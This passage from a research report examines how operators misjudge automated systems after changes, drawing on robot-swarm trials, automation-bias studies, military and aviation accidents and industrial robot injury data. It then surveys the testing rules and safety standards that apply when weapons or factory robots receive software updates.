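*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work. Its swarm commander followed the mission on a screen but did not command the robots. An operator turned the plan into orders, a "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and the individual robots, and two other roles covered work in the field. An army that based its staffing on the claim that "one person can supervise 100 robots" would therefore need to add several more people.

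The exercise also did not test the hardest judgement in combat, which is deciding whether a person is hostile. A robot recognised a hostile fighter by reading a tag and looking up its number, but in a real town a person or a machine would have to make that judgement. The results show that one person can send many robots to search places and respond to clear signals, but not that the same person could check 100 possible targets.

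The commanders had the most trouble when they could not rely on the software's choices. In an early shift with both physical and simulated robots, the team realised that the software would assign either kind to an order. One commander was told to use only simulated quadcopters and had to select them one by one. A mistake could have launched a real quadcopter near the safety crew. The commander described feeling "red lined" when this kind of work was continuous.

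That finding probably applies to other systems too. Software that picks robots lets one commander direct many of them, but only while the commander trusts its choices. An update that makes those choices less predictable could multiply the commander's work, even if the number of robots stayed the same.

Older machines can add to the problem. On 17 November, the team's 3DR Solo quadcopters, an older model, began falling out of the sky in the strongest winds the team had worked in. The commander had just restored the data feed that showed where the robots were, and then tried to call back all the remaining Solos. Treating all quadcopters as interchangeable had worked in calmer weather, but now the commander needed to know which ones were old.

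The 3 per cent figure from Fort Campbell applies to robots, a headset and a network that date from 2021. A better network might have prevented the longest spell of overload, but a larger swarm or a more complicated mission could make overload more common.

### Who relies on a machine's advice

People also differ in how readily they accept advice from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a person or an AI system. They registered their predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to fit the predictions to the results afterwards.

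Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were more likely to show automation bias (relying too much on an automated system), and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was, how much people trusted AI in general, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

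The middle of this curve is the worrying part for armies, because a short course in a drone's autonomous mode might leave a sceptical recruit there. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. To test this, researchers would need to measure the same trainees before training, after it, and again once they had some experience.

The effect of describing an adviser as competent also matters for updates, because suppliers normally announce that a new version is better. In the assembly-line example, a player who heard that errors had halved might accept more advice just when looking for new errors was most important. If the supplier knew which kinds of box the program had become worse at, an announcement listing them would be more useful.

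The nine-country sample represents the general public much better than a class of students would, but probably few of its members had operated military equipment. Many people have also gained experience with AI since 2023. The shape of the curve may still be right even if a typical recruit in 2026 starts further along it.

### Whether displays and explanations help

People might adjust to a change more quickly if the machine showed how confident it was in each answer. In the assembly-line example, suppose the new version reports low confidence on eight of its ten new errors. A player who computes those eight boxes accepts only two wrong answers and earns $2.48 per 100 boxes, instead of $1.20. But if the program also reports low confidence on 20 boxes it gets right, and the player computes those as well, earnings fall to $1.68. If it reports high confidence on all ten errors, the display doesn't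 help. The benefit therefore depends on how well the reported confidence separates right answers from wrong ones after the update.

Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations could help people understand how a new version differs from the old one, and so reduce the need for retraining. They did not test this in the game, where players learned only from the result of each decision.

The 2014 meta-analysis found no evidence that clearer displays reduced the harm when automation failed. But it included too few experiments to detect a modest benefit, and it explicitly leaves open the possibility that good displays help.

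DARPA's contest for robots that explore tunnels and caves allowed each team only one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that had planned for its robots to work with very little human help. At the team's first event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the team added more and more capable robots, until small improvements to the controls and displays reduced it sharply.

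The contest team was describing its own work and had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much each improvement contributed. The supervisor could catch false reports only by checking them against other information. A screen that displayed only "object found" would have made the job look easier without making the reports more accurate.

### Students, simulators and trained crews

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Another used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and only three used experts. The researchers found no sign that experts escaped the harm from automation failures, but three experiments are too few to be sure.

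Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complicated workplaces at all. They accept that the 18 studies were reasonably chosen, but they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from a simple task may not extrapolate to, say, a power plant. They prefer to derive general principles from observations of complex work.

The objection is persuasive for exact figures, because a factory cannot use a correlation of −0.34 from simple tasks to predict how many more mistakes its technicians will make next year. It is less persuasive against the basic result on updates. If people misjudge a program after one change to a simple rule, they are unlikely to do better with a robot whose failures follow no rule that anyone can write down.

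Experience could make the drop in performance smaller for a trained crew than it was in the experiment. The players could not judge the boxes themselves, whereas an infantry veteran may see that software has marked a farm vehicle as a tank. But an expert may also have years of habits built around the old version, and those could take longer to change than habits formed over 75 boxes.

OFFSET came closer to real working conditions. The team averaged 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, often in the cold. About 15 minutes before the visitors' demonstration, the commander gave the highest possible stress rating, although nobody was in physical danger from an enemy. People under fire might have more reason to question a machine's choice but less time to do it.

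However, there were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. They had worked on the project since October 2017 and used the control software for three to eight hours a week. When something changed, they knew why or could ask the colleague who had changed it. A soldier who received the same robots after a two-week course would have neither advantage, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what one person could do with that equipment.

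Factory robots may fail too rarely for their operators to learn from the failures. Players in the game saw the old Marvin make about 15 errors in 75 boxes, which gave them plenty of chances to work out the rule. A robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time needs about 1,500 cycles to make 15 errors, or a shift and a half at 1,000 cycles a shift. At 99.9 per cent it needs 15 shifts. If the supplier updates the 99.9 per cent robot's software every two weeks, a technician who works ten shifts in that time will see about ten failures of each version, and may still be learning where it fails when the next version arrives.

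## What accident investigations found when operators misjudged automation

Most operators of a reliable machine never see it fail badly, so accident inquiries are often the only detailed record of a serious failure. Investigators can work out what the machine did, what its operators had learned about it and how they reacted. But each inquiry covers a single accident, and investigators often disagree about what caused it.

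### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot had entered service 19 years earlier. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who has worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years, describes how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and its software can more easily misidentify what the radar detects. The Army therefore told the first crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against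 Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve every step. The Army regarded this as a success, and afterwards it cut training and assigned less experienced crews to Patriot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that by 2003 the Army was training Patriot operators to trust the software. That training makes sense against a mass missile attack, but in 30 days of war the crews faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

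With so many friendly flights, even very accurate software can be dangerous. Suppose it misidentifies only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would make about four such mistakes, so the share of apparent missiles that were really friendly aircraft would be

4.1 ÷ (9 + 4.1) ≈ 31 per cent

Even if the software was right 99.99 per cent of the time, an operator could be wrong to trust it when it reported a missile. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 engagements in the war (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft.

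Patriot classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, so the Patriot crew believed they were under attack. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft as friendly, and found that the crew had followed the rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Defense Science Board considered the problem much wider, because the identification system had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. Data links between radars were also weak, so a crew that doubted the software had few other sources to check.

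After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to give people more control. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that none could fire before someone had checked the target again. Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

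Nobody had updated the software between the two accidents, but the commanders had changed the procedure. Under the new procedure, a command that sounded like preparation was in effect an order to fire. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Better training might help an officer who does not know, while one who forgets may need a clearer display.

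An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer, because the evidence available at the time justified stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that both crews did what the Army had taught them. He is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992 and may see the accidents as confirmation. But he wrote that warning 11 years before the accidents, which makes it better evidence than an explanation constructed afterwards.

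The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask first. Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq launched no more of them. The Army later added checks to its launch decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that operators still changed jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes continued in tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

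### The collision of USS John S. McCain

The USS John S. McCain was a crewed destroyer, not a robot, but its sailors steered it through a computer system with touch screens. On 21 August 2017, it turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died in the collision and 48 were injured.

The US Navy's 2017 report found that some of the sailors at the controls were on temporary assignment from USS Antietam, a cruiser with a significantly different steering system. They had not had enough training to make up for the difference. A technician who moves between two generations of robot arm is in a similar position, but can usually stop the machine.

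The accident began when the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to control both the steering and the engines. He ordered a sailor at the next console, the lee helm, to take over the engines. During the transfer, someone accidentally moved the steering to the lee helm as well. The helmsman's controls stopped working, and he reported a loss of steering. According to the Navy, the helmsman had been holding a little right rudder, and the transfer returned the rudder to the centre, so the ship started to drift left.

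The lee helmsman then tried to slow the ship, but the controls for the two propellers were not linked, so he slowed only the left one. This made the ship turn left faster. About three minutes after the report of lost steering, the ship hit the tanker. PassageMaker, which reproduces the official findings, lists no fault in the steering machinery. An emergency button at the ship's control console would have restored control and probably prevented the collision, but nobody pressed it. Like the pilots Woods and Sarter studied, the crew did not realise which setting the controls were in.

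Unlike the Patriot crews, who had trusted their system too much, the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, trusted his too little. gCaptain reports that the navigation system had indicated more than 60 "major steering faults" that month, and that Sanchez often ordered the crew to run it in backup manual mode. His distrust was reasonable, but the backup mode made the ship easier to mishandle because it lacked a safeguard against transferring the steering by accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, recommended keeping the computer-assisted modes on except in an emergency.

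The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) names poor Navy oversight, which led to poor training and procedures, as the probable cause. The 27 findings that PassageMaker reproduces also cover the touch-screen design, severe fatigue, and written instructions that left out the steps for transferring control. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* also cites the decision to transfer engine control in crowded waters. Professional Mariner reported that Sanchez pleaded guilty to negligence and that the Navy decided to replace the touch screens with mechanical controls.

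*Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both this collision and the Patriot shootings partly to how the military develops and buys software. It quotes a Navy review that criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on people skilled with older equipment. That fits the sailors from the Antietam. But a tired sailor with years on the McCain could also have transferred the steering by mistake, because the design allowed it and the instructions were incomplete. Unfamiliarity may better explain why the crew did not recognise the mistake in the three minutes they had.

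### A new function on a familiar aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX, though also not a robot, is a clear case of a manufacturer adding an automatic function to a familiar machine without telling its operators. The function, MCAS, pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight repeatedly triggered MCAS. The crew did not know MCAS existed, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing then told airlines how to respond. In March 2019 the same failure occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the pilots switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down, as Boeing had advised. But they could not move the controls by hand at that speed, and they appear to have switched the motor back on. All 157 people on board died.

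The second Boeing 737 MAX crash shows that telling operators about a new function may not be enough. US investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly, but had not tested them with all the alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the earlier Lion Air crash, including the missing information about the function, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the flight.

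### Uncrewed boats

Much less is publicly known about mishaps with newer uncrewed machines. In August 2025 Reuters described two accidents during US Navy tests of drone boats. In one, a boat stalled off California, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, another manufacturer's drone boat hit its side and jumped over its deck. In the other, a drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water but refused medical treatment.

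A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error combined in both cases, and that the boats' onboard systems failed to communicate properly with separate autonomy software. If so, the towing accident closely resembles the F/A-18 shooting, because people treated a machine as inactive when it could still act. But an unnamed source's summary is far weaker evidence than an official inquiry with a timeline, and it does not establish, for example, whether the crew knew that the towed boat could accept commands.

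Investigators attributed deaths in Zaporizhzhia to Russian drones in July 2026. Nobody was supervising those drones in flight, so the deaths raise a different problem from operators misjudging automation.

### Deaths around industrial robots

Industrial accidents more often involve a person who enters a robot's working area than a supervisor who misreads a screen. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths by searching official accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the person. Thirty-four of the deaths involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones.

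At least 24 of the 41 people (58.5 per cent) died during robot maintenance. The descriptions give the type of maintenance for 17 of these deaths, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Ten of the 41 descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or safety curtain. The figures of 24 and ten are minimums because many descriptions were only a few lines long.

Clearing a jam is dangerous because a stopped robot may just be waiting for a signal. One worker was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed him. Another had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine began its next cycle. A third accidentally set off a light sensor, and a robotic platform hit him. The power was still on in each case. The standard precaution is to cut the power and lock the switch so nobody can turn it back on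 while someone is inside.

Workers may misjudge a robot even when it is not new or sophisticated. The CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) describes an accident in which neither the operator nor the other workers seem to have realised that the back of a moving robot could crush someone against a fixed pole. The robot was doing its normal job, and the danger came from the position of the pole. The barrier around the robot was better at preventing accidental entry than at stopping someone who meant to go in.

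A worker can also know the danger and take the risk anyway. Cutting the power to a whole cell may stop production for half an hour, while pulling out a jammed part takes ten seconds. The accident descriptions rarely show whether the worker forgot the rule, had never learned it or was trying to save time.

### Injuries in Ohio

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they provide more data. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims. In about 85 per cent of them, the worker missed no work or at most a week. Six people were left with a permanent total disability.

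Many of these injuries had little to do with automation. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, accounted for 21 per cent of the claims, and falls, slips and trips for 11 per cent. In 202 cases the robot had no power. A count of every injury near a robot is therefore a poor measure of how often people misunderstood one.

Suresh and colleagues also classified 76 per cent of the claims as involving robots in collaborative applications. This category includes any claim in which someone worked with a robot on a job such as welding, assembly or moving materials. The data start in 2001, seven years before Universal Robots sold its first collaborative arm, so many of these robots must have been older types. The figure therefore does not show that collaborative arms are especially dangerous.

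Mobile robots accounted for 64 claims, or 6 per cent, but seven deaths, or 17 per cent, in Layne's study. A heavy driverless forklift may be more likely than a fixed arm to kill the person it hits. However, the two studies cover different places and years, and seven deaths are too few for a reliable comparison.

Temporary agency workers in manufacturing filed 98 of the claims, or 9 per cent. Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often lack safety training and familiarity with the workplace, much like the sailors from the Antietam. But nobody knows what share of the people working near robots in Ohio were temporary, so we can't tell from the 9 per cent figure whether they were at greater risk than permanent staff.

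*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) analysed severe injuries that employers had reported to the US workplace safety regulator. Suresh and colleagues put the total at 77 between 2015 and 2022. Finger amputations were a particular concern. A robot that stops when it detects a person's body may still close its gripper on a finger. The paper recommends sensors that can detect individual fingers and hands.

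None of the three studies covers robots with a learned policy. Layne's data end in 2017, Ohio's in 2020, and the severe-injury reports in 2022, a year before Google DeepMind presented RT-2.

### How many accidents involved something new

Operators faced something unfamiliar in several of the best-known cases, but it was not always new technology.

| Case | What was new to the operators | Other causes that investigators or experts named |
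|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Fighting among thousands of friendly flights | Faulty identification, weak data links, training that encouraged trust |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A standby procedure less than two weeks old | False radar track, automatic mode still on |
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | For some sailors, the whole steering system | Fatigue, touch-screen design, poor procedures and oversight |
| 737 MAX, 2018 | An automatic function missing from the manual | Reliance on one sensor, poor maintenance, crew's handling |
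| 737 MAX, 2019 | A function that pilots had learned about four months earlier | Reliance on one sensor, untested assumptions about pilots |

Only the Lion Air crash resulted mainly from an automatic function that the pilots did not know existed. Unfamiliar equipment contributed to the McCain collision, and an unfamiliar procedure contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Every row of the table includes bad design or poor training. Most of the industrial deaths that Layne describes in detail happened because a worker was close to a robot with its power on. A worker with 20 years' experience of the same robot could have died in the same way.

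None of these accidents involved a machine whose software changed every few weeks. They support the claim that people can badly misjudge automation after a change, but they do not show that more frequent changes cause more accidents. Bansal and colleagues' experiment with the box-checking program is better evidence about the pace gap because it compared people who faced a change with people who did not.

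The choice of cases also exaggerates the role of automation. Writers on automation discuss Patriot and the 737 MAX because automation mattered in them, and *Machine Failing* presents its cases to support a theory about military software. A random sample of military accidents would probably include many more vehicle rollovers and engine failures. Readers therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how often automation causes accidents.

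A list of causes does not show how much each one mattered. The McCain's crew might have found the emergency button if they had slept properly, and they might not have needed it if the touch screen had clearly shown which console had the steering. Since removing either cause might have prevented the collision, it makes little sense to assign 40 per cent of the blame to fatigue and 60 per cent to the screen.

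### Why accident files cannot show a trend

Accident files record failures but not how often people used the same machines safely. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. Measured against 41,000 flights, the same two accidents give a rate of about one in 20,000. If each of 60 Patriot units had a chance to misidentify every flight, there were about 2.5 million opportunities for error, and the rate is roughly one in 1.2 million. Patriot can therefore seem reckless or extremely safe, depending on the total chosen for comparison.

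Industrial studies have the same problem. Layne found nine robot-related deaths in 1998–2002, nine in 2003–2007, seven in 2008–2012 and nine in 2013–2017. If the number of robots in American factories doubled over those years, the risk per robot fell by about half. But if factories also fenced off most of the new robots, the risk to a technician who had to go inside the fence may not have fallen at all. To calculate that risk, researchers would need to know how many hours people spent within reach of a robot.

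The deaths are also too few to show anything but a very large change, so a flat count is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If the true average is nine deaths in five years, chance alone will produce between four and 15 in about 95 per cent of such periods. If the danger doubled, to an average of 18, there would still be a 29 per cent chance of 15 deaths or fewer.

Claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards and technology helped, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for every employer. In manufacturing, claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but the pandemic closed many factories for weeks that year.

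Better record-keeping can also create an apparent trend. The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42 per cent in the first half of Layne's period to 73 per cent in the second. But the share of descriptions that named the type of robot also rose, from 53 to 91 per cent, perhaps partly because officials had more space to write after 2011. Maintenance may have become more dangerous, or officials may have mentioned it more often. The total also depends on how researchers search the records. EHS Today reports that government researchers earlier counted at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50 per cent more than Layne found over a period two years longer.

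Accident files also leave out the times when an operator prevented an accident. If a Patriot crew notices that a "missile" is an aircraft and stops the launch, no inquiry follows. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of such close calls in the 1991 war. A new display that doubled the number of successful interventions might save many lives, but the only change in the files would be a few fewer accidents.

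To find out whether updates cause accidents, investigators would need to know when each robot last received an update. Suppose a factory updates its robots every four weeks and has ten accidents, four of them in the first week after an update. Because a quarter of all working time falls in those weeks, chance alone would put four or more of the ten accidents there about 22 per cent of the time. If 40 of 100 accidents fell in those weeks, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number. For a robot that gets regular updates, the reports would also need the software version and its installation date.

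## What testing rules and safety standards require when a machine changes

Even if accident reports recorded every software update, they would reveal a bad one only after it had hurt somebody. Testing rules should catch it earlier. Most of the rules for weapons and industrial robots cover changes in some way, but an update rarely triggers a full new review by itself, because somebody first has to decide that the change is significant enough to require one.

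### Retesting under the Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The White House ordered an update in June 2026, so details of the 2023 edition may change.

Under the directive, a weapon has to pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If engineers change it after its first operational tests, they have to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. They also have to look for new "operating states". A drone's might include searching, tracking and attacking. If an update added a new state, such as circling until a vehicle stops, testers might have to examine that state separately. If it let the drone go straight from searching to attacking, they might have to test the whole weapon again. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation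 decides how much extra testing is needed.

This approach suits programmed software better than trained networks. A retrained network might start mistaking ambulances for army trucks while the drone still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order. The directive defines an operating state loosely enough for testers to treat this as a change of state, and it separately requires the armed services to watch for changes that call for more testing. But it does not automatically require the full operational tests to be repeated for a new network.

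Senior officials also have to approve most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. They must repeat this review for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. The directive does not define "substantially". It exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive ones, such as guns that protect a crewed ship from missiles, from senior review. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review, but not the testing or the legal review. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

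The rules on training are vaguer. The services must certify that operators have learned what a weapon can do, and must review the training "periodically", but an update alone does not require retraining. The controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and give clear feedback on the system's status. That would address the hidden mode changes that Woods and Sarter found in cockpits. But the directive does not require a display to warn a pilot that the software has changed since the last flight.

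The directive also promotes fast change by requiring tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data, partly so they can correct unintended behaviour.

### Three updates to one drone

Suppose a US unit flies a drone whose software recognises tanks, and the supplier trains a new recognition model. How much review the new model needs depends on what the drone is allowed to do when it recognises a tank.

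If an operator chooses every target, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if the new model also recognises fuel trucks. The developer still has to test the change, and lawyers have to review it.

If the drone is allowed to choose targets itself, an update that adds fuel trucks to its targets changes what it can attack, so senior officials would probably have to approve the drone again. An update that only helps it recognise the same tanks better in snow is harder to classify. If officials originally approved attacks on tanks in any weather, that approval may already cover the update. A programme manager who expects monthly updates therefore has a good reason to ask for a broad approval at the start.

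An update can also turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one. Azov's operators normally approve the Hornet's strikes, although one Azov officer said the drone can attack automatically. Under the US rules, a mode intended for such attacks would need senior approval whether or not a unit normally used it. Having an operator order attacks on any tank of a certain model would not remove that requirement, because the directive allows an operator to select a particular formation of tanks as a group, but not a type of tank.

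### Fewer testers in Washington

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that the office had redundant functions and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

The armed services run most tests themselves, so the cut does not halve the amount of testing. However, under the directive, this office decides how much retesting a changed weapon needs. A service with a late programme has less reason to ask for an unwelcome test. Two years before the cut, Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons.

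### Legal review of modified weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review anyway and explicitly includes modifications, which Article 36 does not mention.

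States have to decide when a changed weapon counts as a new one. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons says the reviews should cover existing weapons if a modification alters their function. Teaching a drone to attack fuel trucks alters its function, but improving its recognition of tanks in snow may not.

Lawyers need test results to review a weapon, whatever they decide should trigger the review. They can learn a good deal about a conventional bomb from its specification. But to judge whether a drone can distinguish military fuel trucks from milk tankers, they need error rates measured in conditions like those of the planned attack, and measured again after each retraining.

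A weapon that learns in use could change the day after its review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* uses cyber weapons, which also evolve, as a guide to when states should review AI tools that learn. States could approve a weapon only within measured limits and review it again if it left them. That would work only if someone kept measuring, which an operator cannot do after losing contact with a drone.

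### What states agreed in Geneva

States have also discussed specific rules for changed weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They gave the drafting to a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025) said that states should review any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. It also said that states should keep a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits through machine learning during use, and train operators to understand what its autonomous functions can and cannot do.

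The fuel-truck update would clearly need a review under this draft. Whether the snow update needed one would again depend on somebody's judgement, this time of what is "significant". The draft also used only the word "should", so the review would not be mandatory. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, called for a legally binding version.

A later draft, from July 2026, required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep these requirements. In September the experts agreed on a final text without them. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the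 text. Human Rights Watch does not list the clause on modifications among the deletions, so that clause may have survived.

Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Russia said at a meeting in September that existing law already applies in full and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

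The treaty's review conference ran from 16 to 20 November 2026, and talks continued into the next morning. More than 100 states wanted a binding agreement, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). But the conference decides by consensus, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The states settled on a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

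Molloy estimates that a countermeasure to a new drone capability takes 30 to 40 days to appear. At that rate, 18 to 24 rounds of new capability and countermeasure could pass before the experts finish. A rule about a particular technique would probably be out of date by then, but a rule about when states should retest would still be useful because it would not depend on the technique.

### Standards for factory robots

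ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot, and another covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and any fence. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements and incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share space with people. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is safe around people can become dangerous when it holds a knife.

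Companies that follow the standard assess the risks of the whole application and then choose protective measures. If a new policy moves the arm in ways the assessment did not cover, a new assessment is needed. But no version number or percentage of changed behaviour determines when that is the case. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Factories can limit the effect of an update by keeping learned software out of the safety functions. Engineers commonly design functions such as an arm's protective stop to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the earlier rule for trials without a failure, showing this through testing alone would take about 3 million faultless hours. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or about four months for 1,000 robots. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a conventional circuit from the reliability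 of its parts and from its backup channels, but they have no comparable calculation for a network with billions of parameters. They would have to rely on testing, and start the 3 million hours again after every retraining.

Robots that balance actively are harder to stop safely. If an arm bolted to the floor loses power, its brakes hold it still, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. The International Organization for Standardization has been developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. During an emergency stop, such a robot may have to keep balancing while it crouches or moves to a safe position. If a learned policy does the balancing, the policy is part of the emergency stop, so an update meant to make the robot walk faster could also change how it stops.

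### A new learned policy on a factory arm

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027 and covers both digital and physical changes. A change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

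Suppose a factory installs a new learned policy on an arm that packs boxes, and the arm starts reaching over the top of each box, where a worker often rests a hand. This movement creates a new hazard. If the arm's manufacturer planned for such updates and supplied this one, the change is not a substantial modification, and the manufacturer should already have assessed its risks. If the factory bought the policy elsewhere, someone has to decide what protection the hazard requires. An existing fence may be enough, but if the factory has to add a light curtain and change the safety controls to make it work, the modification is substantial. The factory then takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer and has to show that the affected machinery meets the regulation.

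The definition leaves a gap. A factory might avoid the formal assessment if it deals with the new hazard by slowing the arm or telling workers to keep their hands away, even though instructions usually protect people less reliably than a light curtain does.

The regulation is stricter if machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people and slowing the arm. If the learned system has "self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must assess it before sale. The regulation does not define the term, so it is unclear whether it covers a network that the developer trained once and then froze. Robots with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time.

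Separate rules cover worker training. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to train workers when equipment changes or new technology is introduced. American rules on cutting the power before maintenance require retraining when a changed machine presents a new hazard. The factory should therefore explain the new reach to its packers even if the update needs no formal assessment.

The regulation will also make some accidents easier to investigate. Manufacturers must make it possible to trace, for five years, which versions of safety software have been uploaded to a machine. This would help researchers check whether injuries cluster after updates. But because the rule concerns safety software, the record might leave out other software involved in an accident, such as a control policy for packing that moved a robot's arm over a worker's hand.

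| Rules | What triggers a fresh check | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| US weapon testing | Any change after the first operational tests | How much to retest |
| US senior review | A substantial difference from the approved autonomous weapon | What is substantial |
| Article 36 | A new weapon | Whether a changed weapon is new |
| Draft UN text, December 2025 | A significant impact on targeting or effects | What is significant |
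| ISO 10218 | Risks outside the existing assessment | Whether the assessment still fits |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A substantial modification | Whether the change needs new protection |

### How long a review takes

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor Article 36 sets a time limit for a review, and armies do not routinely publish how long their reviews take. Arguments about delay therefore rest mostly on individual complaints and on estimates of how long testing should take.

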